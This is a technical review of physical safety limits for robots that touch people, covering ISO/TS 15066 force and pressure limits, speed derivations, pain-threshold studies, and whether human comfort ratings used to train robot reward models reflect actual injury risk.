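Here $x$ is the share of men in the group, $\beta_0$ sets the typical threshold for women, $\beta_1$ sets how much higher the threshold is for men, and $\alpha$ sets how widely thresholds differ between people. For slow, blunt pressing on the radius, the forearm bone on the thumb side, the fitted values are $\beta_0 = 4.05$, $\beta_1 = 0.39$ and $\alpha = 0.24$. The proposed limit for this contact is 100 newtons, calculated for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. According to the curve, about 91 per cent of women and 67 per cent of men would feel pain before the force reached that limit.

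The 75th percentile for women alone would be about 75 newtons. To spare nine in ten people in the mixed group any pain, the limit would have to be about 45 newtons. These differences are large for a robot that washes forearms, and they come from choices about which group to protect and what share of it.

### How well the official numbers hold up

Behrens and colleagues report that the Mainz experiment supplied only the pressure limits. The force limits for blunt contact came from estimates in the literature, and ISO treats them as preliminary. Zanella and colleagues instead trace both kinds of limit to the Mainz experiment and to earlier recommendations from German accident insurers.

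For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the limits everywhere except on the skull and face, because people tolerate a brief knock better than a long squeeze. To test impacts, Behrens and colleagues swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms at participants, a little faster each time, until it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow. The whole study included 112 people and tested 28 points on the body.

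Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the official force limits. This table sets some of them beside the proposals from Behrens and colleagues, in newtons:

| Body region | ISO, slow | Behrens, slow | ISO, impact | Behrens, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
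| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Back (lower spine) | 210 | 110 | 420 | 180 |
| Lower arm (muscle and radius) | 160 | 100 | 320 | 170–180 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 120–160 | 280 | 250–390 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 130–150 | 260 | 260 |

The proposed and official limits agree well for the hand and lower leg. On the abdomen, though, the official limit allows nearly twice the proposed force for slow pressing and more than twice for an impact. Behrens and colleagues used a foam-padded disc 3 centimetres across for these tests, and a larger contact area might hurt less at the same force.

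Doubling the slow-contact limit gives a reasonable average limit for impacts but can be badly wrong for a particular spot on the body. For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues calculated impact limits that averaged 1.8 times the slow-contact limits, ranging from 1.1 to 2.7 times. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a clinical trial of impacts at two points on the body, also gives a typical ratio of about two. Most earlier experiments tested only pinching or clamping, according to the paper.

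The pressure limits are in more doubt. Behrens and colleagues tested a control group of 11 people with the same kind of block as in Mainz, and the Mainz thresholds were 2.8 times as high on average. The largest gap was on the abdomen, where the 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 49 in the control group. The Mainz researchers also reported a force of only 36 newtons there. Spread evenly, that force would produce such a pressure only over about a tenth of a square centimetre, but the block's face measures nearly two square centimetres and a soft belly spreads the load.

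Eleven people are too few to settle the matter. The pressure film also left gaps at the block's rounded edges, which Behrens and colleagues had to fill with estimates. But a separate study of 90 men gave thresholds much closer to theirs than to the Mainz values. If Behrens and colleagues are right, the official pressure limits are far too high for soft parts of the body.

### From a force to a speed

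A robot can control its speed before a collision more easily than its force during the collision, so the specification converts each force limit into a speed limit. It models the robot and the body part as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, and the flesh as a spring of stiffness $k$ between them. The robot arrives at speed $v$, and the body part is at rest.

The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed $v_*$. Momentum doesn't change during the collision, so

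$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_* \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy that has gone missing by then is in the spring:

$$\frac{1}{2}m_R v^2 - \frac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2$$

A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds energy $F^2/2k$. If we set the two energies equal and make $F$ the limit for that body part, the highest permitted speed is

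$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

Doubling the force limit doubles the allowed speed. A robot can also move faster if it is lighter, or if the body part it might hit is softer or lighter.

Consider a robot that knocks into someone's hand in mid-air. The contact is brief, so the force limit is 2 × 140 = 280 newtons. The specification gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre, and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. It counts half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus anything the robot carries, so an empty-handed robot with 8 kilograms of moving parts counts as 4 kilograms. Then

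$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{0.6}} \approx 1.4 \text{ m/s}$$

At this speed, the flesh compresses by 3.7 millimetres and the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds. That leaves a robot almost no time to detect the contact and brake, so the limit has to apply before contact.

Now suppose the hand is flat on a table. It can't move away, which has the same effect as making $m_H$ infinite, and the second term under the root disappears:

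$$v_{\max} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

If the robot hit the trapped hand at 1.4 metres per second, the peak force in this model would be about 775 newtons. Someone lying in bed is closer to this case than to the hand in mid-air, because a mattress supports the arm when a robot presses down on it.

### Which limit applies to a trapped hand

Even 0.5 metres per second may be too fast for the trapped hand. If the 140-newton limit for slow contact applies, the robot can move at only 0.26 metres per second. Which limit applies depends on whether a short contact with a trapped hand counts as brief or slow, and Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in their paper *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the specification contradicts itself on this point. It first classifies contacts by whether the body part can move away, but later adds how long the contact lasts.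 A robot that traps a hand and quickly backs off meets only half of each later definition, because the contact is short but the hand cannot move away.

Kirschner and colleagues apply several readings of the limits to four commercial robots. An engineer might use the hand's ordinary mass or treat it as infinite, and might use the limit for brief contact or the one for slow contact. Across these readings, the permitted speed for the robot in the example ranges from 0.26 to 1.4 metres per second.

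Zanella and colleagues find a related error in how the specification handles slow contact. It lowers the force limit but keeps the body part's ordinary mass in the formula, as if the part could still move away. For the example hand, the formula then allows a speed of 0.71 metres per second, which would put about 388 newtons on a trapped hand, nearly three times the 140-newton limit. The researchers recommend using both the lower force limit and an infinite mass wherever a robot could trap someone.

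### Energy, mass and contact area

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) applies the limit directly to energy. A hand with a 280-newton limit can absorb $280^2/(2 \times 75{,}000)$, or about 0.52 joules. Limiting a 4-kilogram robot to this much kinetic energy keeps its speed to at most 0.5 metres per second, the same as for the trapped hand. If the hand is free to move, the robot can have 4 joules of kinetic energy, because most of that energy remains in the motion of the robot and the hand.

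Benzi and colleagues also call the specification too cautious because it assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that bouncing makes no difference to the limit. The derivation supports this, because it covers the collision only until the flesh is most compressed, and any bounce comes afterwards.

The masses in the formula are rough estimates. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification counts it as 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It counts a thigh as 75 kilograms because the leg of a standing person can't easily draw back. The rule for the robot's mass ignores the robot's posture, although an outstretched arm can feel lighter or heavier depending on the direction in which it hits something. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a common research arm, the Franka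 Emika Panda. Near the chest, the simple rule permitted only 57 per cent of the average speed permitted when they accounted for posture. In postures where the rule underestimates the mass, it permits speeds that are too high.

If it is unclear which body part a robot might hit, its speed limit has to be based on the worst case, usually a hit to the face. For the Panda arm, this lowers the limit to 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the head could be trapped.

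Contact area determines whether the force limit or the pressure limit matters. The permitted force is the smaller of the two:

$$F = \min(F_{\text{limit}},\ \text{area} \times p_{\text{limit}})$$

For slow pressing on the forearm muscle, Behrens and colleagues propose a force limit of 100 newtons and a pressure limit of 50 newtons per square centimetre. Suppose a 4-kilogram robot could trap the forearm with the edge of a sponge holder, and its force spreads evenly over the contact. If the edge touches 1 square centimetre, the maximum force is 50 newtons, and the maximum speed is 0.125 metres per second at the specification's forearm stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre. Widening the contact to 2 square centimetres doubles both maximums. Widening it to 4 square centimetres raises them no further, because the force limit now applies. Zanella and colleagues state that permitted speed grows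 in proportion to area, but this holds only while pressure is the tighter limit.

Real contacts rarely spread force evenly, so engineers also need to measure them. Annex N of the 2025 standard describes tests in which the robot strikes a sensor fitted with springs and padding, which takes the place of the body part. *Assessing Safety in Physical Human–Robot Interaction in Industrial Settings* (Samarathunga, Valori and colleagues, 2025) reviews such sensors and reports that one commercial type underestimates the peak force when an impact is shorter than the sensor's response time.

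### Between pain and injury

Staying below pain onset is supposed to prevent injury because pain normally comes first. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022) measures both the point where pain starts and the most that a person can bear. Behrens and colleagues cite early experiments on volunteers that put the onset of bruising or swelling at about three times the force at which pain starts. The proposed impact limit on the back of the hand is 250 newtons, so by that estimate the 775-newton blow to a trapped hand would be around the point where bruises begin.

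Because of this gap, Behrens and colleagues ask whether limits based on pain make robots needlessly slow, and suggest that future standards also consider the onset of injury. None of their participants suffered even a slight injury, but this is weaker evidence that the limits are safe than it seems. Participants stopped each test at their own pain threshold, so someone who felt pain at 30 newtons was never exposed to 100.

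If bruising starts at three times each person's pain threshold, the curve for the radius implies that about 3 per cent of the mixed group would bruise at the proposed limit of 100 newtons. This is only a rough guess, because nobody has shown that the ratio is the same for everyone. But it shows why an average margin between pain and bruising can't guarantee a margin for sensitive people.

Researchers can't ethically measure serious injury on volunteers. Zanella and colleagues describe experiments that measured how much energy it took to break skulls and neck tissue. Such measurements vary less than reports of pain, since a fracture doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but they are little help in predicting bruises or torn skin. Energy alone is also a poor guide to pain, because a needle hurts much more than a foam ball that delivers the same energy.

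Animal experiments supply some of the missing data. Samarathunga and colleagues describe tests in which a falling weight hit skin samples from miniature pigs. The damage went deeper as the force increased, but didn't reach the dermis, the layer beneath the surface, at forces up to 100 newtons. Other researchers have used live pigs, rabbits' forearms and crash-test dummies. A designer can't use any one of these substitutes to determine both when a contact starts to hurt a person and when it injures them.

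### People the limits may not fit

The Mainz volunteers were healthy people of working age, from 16 to 67. Behrens and colleagues excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications or bias the results. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact might damage nearby nerves, so the proposed neck limits are the temple limits multiplied by 1.2.

Many people who need a robot's help with washing would not have qualified for the experiment, but the limits have still been applied to other groups. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a robot arm placed beside disabled workers, with its torque capped so that it could push with no more than about 31 newtons, or roughly 8 newtons per square centimetre over an area of 4 square centimetres. The paper treats this as safe because the official limits for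 the face are 65 newtons and 110 newtons per square centimetre. The margin is wide, but the calculation covers only a steady push and omits the moving arm's momentum.

The volunteer experiments don't show where pain or injury begins for children, whose bodies are smaller. Samarathunga and colleagues describe crash tests with child dummies, which suggested that robots should be lighter and slower. Such tests can indicate a risk of head or chest injury, but not how much pain a child would feel.

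Frail people's skin may tear at a force well below the one that bruises a healthy worker. If their pain thresholds are about the same as a healthy worker's, the margin between pain and injury is smaller for them, and it could disappear. A robot that stayed within the official limits might then tear someone's skin before the contact hurt.

Repeating the Mainz test on people with reduced sensation would give them higher limits than healthy people, although their skin is no stronger. Someone who can barely feel their forearm would let the block press much harder before reporting pain. Limits for these patients need to be based on what the tissue can withstand. PrioriTouch calculates its first comfort thresholds from published pain limits, so it would also need a different starting point for them.

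Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards don't address the strain from prolonged or repeated loading. The algometer test ends within moments of the first pain, and the speed formula covers only collisions. An exoskeleton strap or a robot's forearm resting on someone's abdomen could stay below every official limit and still cause harm after an hour.

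## Whether ratings of safety and comfort track physical harm

A patient may give 5 out of 5 to a contact that is slowly damaging her skin, and a comfort model will then learn to repeat it. The argument for treating ratings as a guide to injury risk goes roughly like this:

1. People sense when a robot's motion or touch is likely to harm them.
2. They report what they sense.
3. The reward model learns what they report.
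4. So behaviour that scores highly under the model is unlikely to cause harm.

There are good reasons to think that ratings of safety and comfort track physical harm. Pain usually comes before injury, and engineers already rely on reports of pain when they set force limits. People can also take account of failures they have never seen in person. *Robots in the City* (2026) includes comments from people in Korea about what made street robots seem safe or unsafe. One man worried about humanoids because he had watched a YouTube video of one thrashing as it fell. A designer who ran an hour of trials with a humanoid that worked properly would probably never see that hazard.

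But each of the first three steps misses some harmful contacts. Suppose people notice 90 of every 100 harmful contacts and report 90 per cent of those, and the model gives low scores to 90 per cent of the reported ones. The model then gives low scores to about 73 of the 100. A robot that avoids low scores will stop making those 73 contacts and keep making the other 27, which the model rates as good.

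### Harm that nobody feels

A patient with no feeling in her forearm may give a robot's stroke a high rating even when the edge of the sponge holder digs into her skin. Her rating is honest, so asking her again won't correct the mistake. Ratings from other patients could help, since most of them would complain. But a personalised model protects her less as it fits her own ratings more closely.

A pressure sore can form when sustained pressure closes small blood vessels and cuts off blood to the tissue they supply. The harm depends on how long the pressure lasts as well as how strong it is. Most people become uncomfortable and shift position, but someone who can't feel the pressure or can't move stays in the same position. Suppose a robot holds up a patient's heel while it washes her leg, and she rates the hold as comfortable after two minutes. If the reward model's only features are force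 and speed, it will give the same score to holding her heel with the same force for two hours.

The third premise also fails here, because the sore may not appear for days. If a nurse finds it on Thursday, the patient has already rated every contact since Monday well, and the model has learned from those ratings. To correct the model, someone would have to enter the nurse's finding as a new label, and the robot would need a record of where it pressed, how hard and for how long.

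A patient can feel a hidden sharp edge only once it touches her, so until then she has to judge by appearances. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such judgements with a silicone robot hand in *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction*. Thirty people handled the hand for two minutes and then rated videos of it making 15 different motions on or near a human forearm. The researchers used videos partly to protect participants from harm.

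Every contact in the videos had a force below 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a 10-gram object, so none was forceful enough to hurt. The ratings still varied widely. People rated slow poking, tapping and stroking highest, and fast contact lower. They also rated most motions that came close without touching as less safe than slow touch, because the near misses looked like malfunctions. A model fitted to these ratings could score touching someone as safer than missing them.

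One participant took the visible bending of the fingers as proof that the hand was soft. Several liked transparent material because they could check that nothing rigid was inside. These are sensible ways to judge a robot hand, but they would not reveal a sharp edge under an opaque soft cover. An eye tracker also showed that people watched the soft hand throughout, although it was attached to a rigid robot arm that could do much more damage.

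### Pain that comes too late

Suppose a robot traps a patient's hand against a bed rail. She feels it and shouts, so the first two premises hold. But in a collision like the one in the earlier speed calculation, the force peaks about a hundredth of a second after contact, long before she can react. Until contact, the approach felt like all the others, which she had rated well, so her ratings give no warning of the first injury.

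They may not prevent the second injury either. If the model has no feature for the rail behind her hand, it may learn to penalize the arm's speed instead, as in the earlier example of the sponge holder's edge. The robot would then slow down but still trap hands against rails.

### A fast robot that always stops in time

People can also feel unsafe with a robot that is very unlikely to hit them. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms*, had 48 people sort small parts at a table while a lightweight robot arm moved cubes from one side of them to the other. The robot used four different planners, all of which had to obey a rule for keeping a safe distance:

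$$v_h\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \varepsilon \le d$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the person and a part of the robot, and $v$ is the speed of that part. The rule assumes the person might rush towards the robot at $v_h$ = 2 metres per second. The robot takes $T$ = 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at $a$ = 5 metres per second squared, and $\varepsilon$ = 4 millimetres allows for measurement error. The first term is how far the person could travel before the robot stops. The next two are how far the robot travels in that time.

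At 1 metre per second, the robot has to stay at least 80 centimetres away from a person. At half that speed it can come as close as 48 centimetres, and it has to stand still if it is closer than about 20 centimetres. A person could still bump into the robot, but only after it had stopped.

The first planner kept the robot on a fixed path and slowed it whenever the person got close. The second continually replanned the path to go around the person, which let the robot move faster. The other two were versions of these that also slowed the robot when the person's heart rate rose. A rise of 20 beats per minute halved the speed limit. Each participant worked beside the robot for four minutes with each planner, and the researchers used every possible order equally often.

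The replanning robot took 11.8 seconds per cube on average, compared with 20.0 seconds on the fixed path. Of the four planners, participants ranked the fixed path safest, with an average rank of 2.15, and replanning least safe, with 2.77, even though replanning used a slightly stricter version of the distance rule. Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that people felt less safe with replanning because the robot sometimes moved faster and was harder to predict.

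Slowing the robot in response to people's heart rate didn't make them feel safer. On the fixed path it made them slightly more anxious, with an average rating of 4.08 out of 5 compared with 4.31 without it. This was perhaps because the robot stopped more often. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and heart rate didn't differ reliably between the planners.

The order of the planners mattered more than this. Whichever planner came first got an average rating of 3.91, and whichever came second got 4.27. The robot's protection against collisions did not change between the first four minutes and the next. A model fitted to these ratings without accounting for order could score a planner higher just because people had already got used to the robot.

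The fixed path may still be the right choice. Working beside an unpredictable machine all day is tiring, and managers might accept some loss of speed to spare workers that strain. But the distance rule already stops the robot before any collision, so the fixed path would make workers calmer without making them physically safer.

### Measuring feelings and danger together

To find out whether ratings track danger, researchers have to measure both in the same study, and few do. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They kept 20 in which real people gave feedback to a learning robot and the researchers measured effects on both the people and the robot. Ten of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

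Most of the studies that measured people's reactions measured satisfaction or mental workload. The review lists four studies that measured robot behaviour affecting physical safety, such as collisions. Only one study measured perceived safety, and it isn't one of those four. By this count, none of the 20 studies measured both, so none can show whether people who feel safer are also less likely to be harmed.

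The count is uncertain, though. Participants in PrefCLM, the one study on the list, mainly rated satisfaction and personalisation. Elsewhere in the review, Coroiu and colleagues credit two other studies it covers with improving outcomes such as perceived safety. A search of more than one database might also have found others.

An experiment in a virtual workshop measured both danger and participants' feelings. The researchers recruited 48 people from their institute's two sites in Germany. While participants sorted crates for up to 15 minutes, the robot serving them crossed the paths of two others. Participants gave a thumbs up or down to the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" A prompted group saw the question after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while a volunteering group opened it themselves.

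The researchers excluded four people who never answered, leaving a sample of 44. It is unclear whether these four felt perfectly safe, were too busy or forgot. The analysis therefore covers only people who give feedback, but a robot also has to be safe for people who don't.

The researchers measured physical danger as the inverse of the time to collision. If the robot is 2 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds, so the value is 0.5 per second. For each answer, they took the highest value in the five seconds before the person saw the question. They measured perceived safety with a questionnaire after the session.

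They then estimated how each measure was related to the chance of a thumbs up. The table gives changes in the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a thumbs up to that of a thumbs down. A positive number means more approval. The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals, which probably contain the true values if the model is right. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

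| Measure | Effect on prompted answers | Difference for volunteered answers | Effect on volunteered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 0.07 (−0.41 to 0.57) | 1.0 (0.13 to 1.9) | about 1.07 |
| Threat to the person, on a log scale | −0.114 (−0.29 to 0.039) | 0.16 (−0.01 to 0.35) | about 0.05 |
| Threat to the other robots | −1.03 (−3.7 to 1.7) | −1.12 (−4 to 1.8) | about −2.15 |

In the group that volunteered answers, each additional unit of perceived safety on the questionnaire's normalised scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs up by about 2.9. For someone who would otherwise give a thumbs up 78 per cent of the time, a one-unit increase would raise that to 91 per cent. In the prompted group, questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to people's answers.

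The interval of 0.13 to 1.9 may be too narrow, because this part of the analysis treats each person's answers as independent. In the volunteering group, the standard deviation of approval rates across people was 0.28. It would have been about 0.2 if all answers had been independent and had the same chance of approval. Differences in perceived safety explain some of the extra variation, but probably not all.

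The result for physical threat is harder to interpret. Coroiu and colleagues say that volunteered feedback seems more sensitive to safety violations. If so, volunteered approval should fall more steeply than prompted approval as the threat rises. In the table, prompted approval falls slightly with threat, by 0.114. The effect for volunteered answers is 0.16 higher, at about +0.05, so volunteered approval doesn't visibly fall as the robot becomes more threatening.

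This reading depends on whether the analysis coded a thumbs up as 1 or 0, which the paper never states. The paper describes the average answers of 0.93 and 0.78 as positive, so 1 must mean a thumbs up there. The perceived-safety analysis is consistent with this coding, since the volunteering group's baseline is lower by 1.19, close to the 1.32 difference in log-odds between 0.93 and 0.78. The researchers' interpretation would be right if they had reversed the coding for the threat analysis alone, but nothing in the paper suggests this.

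Either way, the effect is tiny and the interval for the difference includes zero. If the logarithm is natural, multiplying the threat by 2.7 would raise volunteered approval from 78 per cent to about 79. The estimates for threat to the other robots are larger, but so uncertain that the true effects could be positive or negative.

These results don't show that participants failed to notice danger. The robot stopped whenever it came within 1 metre of anyone, so, as Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge, it always technically kept a sufficient distance. Someone who watched it rush up and stop could reasonably give it a thumbs up. The experiment supports letting people volunteer feedback when the aim is to learn how safe they feel. But because the robot was never about to hit anyone, the experiment can't show whether approval would fall if it were.

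### When people don't notice the robot coming

*Virtual Barriers in Augmented Reality for Safe and Effective Human-Robot Cooperation* (Hoang, Chan and colleagues, 2021) used a real robot arm, which sometimes came too close to people. Thirteen people programmed the arm to smooth a sheet of material and then worked beside it, once using an ordinary computer screen and once wearing a headset that drew a virtual cylinder around them. With the headset, the robot stopped and planned a new path whenever its route crossed the cylinder, a protection people did not have when they used the screen.

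When people used the screen, the experimenter had to stop the robot once or twice per participant on average, because it had hit or was about to hit the person or something nearby. The experimenter never had to stop it when people used the headset.

Participants rated how far they agreed that a collision "can happen anytime". On average, they correctly saw collisions as less likely with the headset, but about half of them rated it slightly worse than the screen. Hoang and colleagues suggest that these people didn't realise how dangerous the unprotected robot was. It was white, rounded and slow, and six of the 13 participants had never programmed a robot. The cylinder was also faint, so some people may not have seen that it was protecting them.

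A reward model's scores for the two systems would have depended heavily on whether participants gave ratings or comparisons. The average rating favoured the headset because the people who felt safer with it felt much safer. A comparison records only which option someone prefers, so if the researchers had asked "With which system was a collision less likely?", the answers might have split about evenly. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would then have given the two systems nearly equal scores, even though the experimenter had to stop the robot with only one of them.

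The study was small, and the two systems differed in more than the protection they gave. People found the screen harder to use and sometimes put obstacles in the wrong place, which caused some of the collisions with objects. Still, participants faced a real risk of being hit, and many didn't notice it.

### What fear picks up

Virtual reality lets researchers test speeds that would be too dangerous with a real robot. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025) had 56 people pick up blocks across a table from a virtual robot arm. The arm moved at 60, 120 or 180 degrees per second, all above the maximum in current standards, according to the paper. Average fear, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very much"), rose from 1.18 at the slowest speed to 1.33 and then 1.67 at the fastest.

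Fear increased with speed, and a faster robot hits harder, so the ratings ranked the speeds correctly by potential harm. But a designer who accepted any average below 2 would have approved all three speeds. Haney and colleagues interpret the low ratings as a sign that people felt safe and trusted the robot. They also note that participants knew the virtual arm couldn't hit them, which probably explains much of why the ratings were low.

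Over the 27 trials, people's fear and surprise fell and their hands moved faster. According to the paper, sudden movements near a robot can increase the risk of a collision and the force of contact. If people behaved the same way beside a real arm, they might rate it as increasingly safe while their own movements made a collision more dangerous. The experiment didn't record collisions, so it can't show whether this happens.

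*Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which people loaded boxes onto a virtual warehouse robot. The number of participants, their ages and experience, and the ethics protocol are the same as in the robot-arm study, so the same 56 people probably took part in both, and the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

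The robot travelled at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second. Average fear ratings were:

| Path | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Curved | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.29 |

Tripling a robot's speed multiplies its kinetic energy by nine, but fear hardly changed on the straight path, though it rose at the highest speed on the curved path. Haney and colleagues think people felt safer on the straight path because they could see the robot better. Seeing the robot coming should reduce collisions by giving people a chance to move away, but it doesn't make a collision less severe. People may therefore have responded to how likely the robot was to hit them and ignored how much it would hurt.

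The ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that this result is only suggestive. The researchers attribute the low fear ratings partly to people knowing that a virtual robot can't hurt them, and they recommend using the results only to compare conditions.

### A safety index with a personal setting

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, try to bring physical and perceived safety together in one formula. Their index runs from 0, meaning unsafe, to 1, meaning safe. With the distances they suggest, it is

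$$\text{index} = \left(\frac{d - d_{\text{stop}} - 0.46}{3.7 - 0.46}\right)^{\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the person in metres and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is the distance the robot needs to stop at its current closing speed. The formula sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The exponent $\rho$ is personal. A low value means that the person tolerates a robot at close range.

To estimate $\rho$, the researchers had 61 people, mostly students, take part in a simulated medical evacuation. A wheeled robot carried 31 of them as casualties, while the other 30 stood by its route. Each person went through six trials and rated how safe they had felt. The robot didn't adapt to anyone. Afterwards, the researchers found, for each person, the value of $\rho$ that brought the index closest to that person's ratings. These values averaged 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders.

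For a robot standing still 1 metre away, the index is 0.18 with the average bystander's $\rho$ and 0.59 with the average casualty's. A robot that had to keep the index above 0.5 would stay about 2 metres from the bystander but could come as close as 0.8 metres to the casualty. If the casualty tolerates the robot because she has never seen one fail, the formula gives her a smaller margin for a reason unrelated to how safe she is.

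The formula does contain a limit that doesn't depend on people's feelings. The index is 0 for every value of $\rho$ whenever the robot is closer than 0.46 metres plus its stopping distance. But a robot that carries or washes someone has to come closer than that, so the index would be 0 throughout the task.

Pandey and colleagues report that the fitted index correlated with a separate rating of general safety, at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties. Both come from the same people's judgements, so the correlation mainly shows that their answers to different questions agreed. The study did not measure harm, so neither the index nor the rating can be checked against it.

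$\rho$ can also misrepresent how people feel. Casualties rated the robot's approach as less safe than bystanders did (3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.29), yet their lower $\rho$ makes them look more at ease, probably because the robot came much closer to them. A middling rating at close range and a good rating from farther away both give a low $\rho$.

Between the first and second trials, casualties' average rating of the approach rose from 3.58 to 4.11, while their fitted index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The paper discusses only the fall in the index and concludes that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. But the researchers describe fitting one $\rho$ to each person, so the index could change between trials only if the robot's distance or speed changed. Casualties seem to have become more comfortable while the robot happened to move in a way that lowered the index.

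### Why injuries are missing from the data

No ethics committee would let researchers injure volunteers to see how they rate it. Researchers therefore choose methods that prevent harmful contact, and the ratings they collect come almost entirely from situations in which nobody could get seriously hurt:

| Study | Ratings collected | What protected people |
|---|---|---|
| Haney and colleagues, robot arm | 1,512 trials | The robot was virtual |
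| Haney and colleagues, mobile robot | 1,008 trials | The robot was virtual |
| Wang and colleagues, soft hand | 450 video ratings | People watched videos of contact below 0.1 newtons |
| Pandey and colleagues | 366 trials | The robot moved at 0.75 metres per second or less |
| Coroiu and colleagues | About 310 answers | The robot was virtual and stopped at 1 metre |
| Tusseyeva and colleagues | 192 trials | The robot stopped before it could hit anyone |
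| Hoang and colleagues | 26 questionnaires | The experimenter stopped the robot by hand |

These precautions are right, but they leave us with no injuries in the data. We can still learn that fear rises with speed, but we can't learn what risk of injury goes with a given level of fear, even with better statistics.

Simply running more trials with a real robot doesn't help much if harm is rare. Suppose one contact in 10,000 causes an injury. The chance that 1,000 rated trials include at least one is

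$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

or roughly 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the model learns from data in which nothing bad ever happens. If all 1,000 trials go well, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the injury rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without an injury.

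Even if a reward model accounted for the exact injury rate, it could favor the wrong action, because a rating scale has a lowest score. Suppose a firm stroke gets an average rating of 4.6 when it causes no injury, a gentle stroke always gets 4.5, and an injured patient gives the lowest rating, 1. If the firm stroke injures one patient in 10,000, its average rating falls only to 4.5996, so a robot that maximizes the average rating would still choose it. The gentle stroke has the higher average only if the firm one injures more than about one patient in 36.

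The first three premises are true in this example, since the patient feels the injury and reports it, and the model learns the average rating perfectly. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because in an average rating a broken wrist counts as only a few points worse than pleasant stroking. Comparisons have the same problem, since a preference for avoiding a broken wrist counts the same as a preference for warmer water.

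Near misses are more common than injuries, so researchers can learn from them. Time to collision in the virtual workshop and the experimenter's emergency stops in the barrier study both measure near misses. These measures work best for collisions, because a robot that often comes close to hitting someone is likely to do so eventually. They can't detect a hidden edge that gives no warning before it cuts someone. For pressure sores, the nearest equivalent might be skin that stays red after the robot lets go, which someone would have to check for.

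Routine use could eventually provide enough baths. Twenty robots that each gave five baths a day would give 30,000 in 300 days. The ratings still wouldn't reflect injuries that patients can't feel, so nurses would have to check patients' skin after the baths, including those rated 5, and record what they found.

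## Combining learned comfort with fixed physical limits

A comfort model fitted to a patient's ratings contains no information about which forces would injure her, so that information has to come from another source. Suppose a robot arm that washes patients in bed has such a model, a camera that measures how much soap each stroke removes, and a force sensor behind the sponge. Its designer could add comfort, cleaning and force into one score. Another option is to forbid every stroke above a certain force and have the robot look for the most comfortable of the rest. A third is to use the patient's feedback to set the limit.

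### Comfort, cleaning and force in one score

A weighted sum for the arm might be

$$\text{score} = \text{comfort} + 20 \times \text{share of soap removed} - \lambda \times \text{peak force}$$

where comfort runs from 1 to 5. A gentle stroke at 10 newtons has a comfort of 4.5 and removes 60 per cent of the soap, or 20 per cent if the soap has dried. A hard scrub at 200 newtons gets the lowest comfort score, 1, but removes 95 per cent either way. That force is above even the official 160-newton limit for slow contact with the forearm. The robot can also hover above the skin, which is comfortable and removes nothing.

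| Soap | λ | Hovering | Gentle stroke | Hard scrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.01 | 4.5 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| Fresh | 0.05 | 4.5 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Dried | 0.05 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Dried | 2 | 4.5 | −11.5 | −380 |

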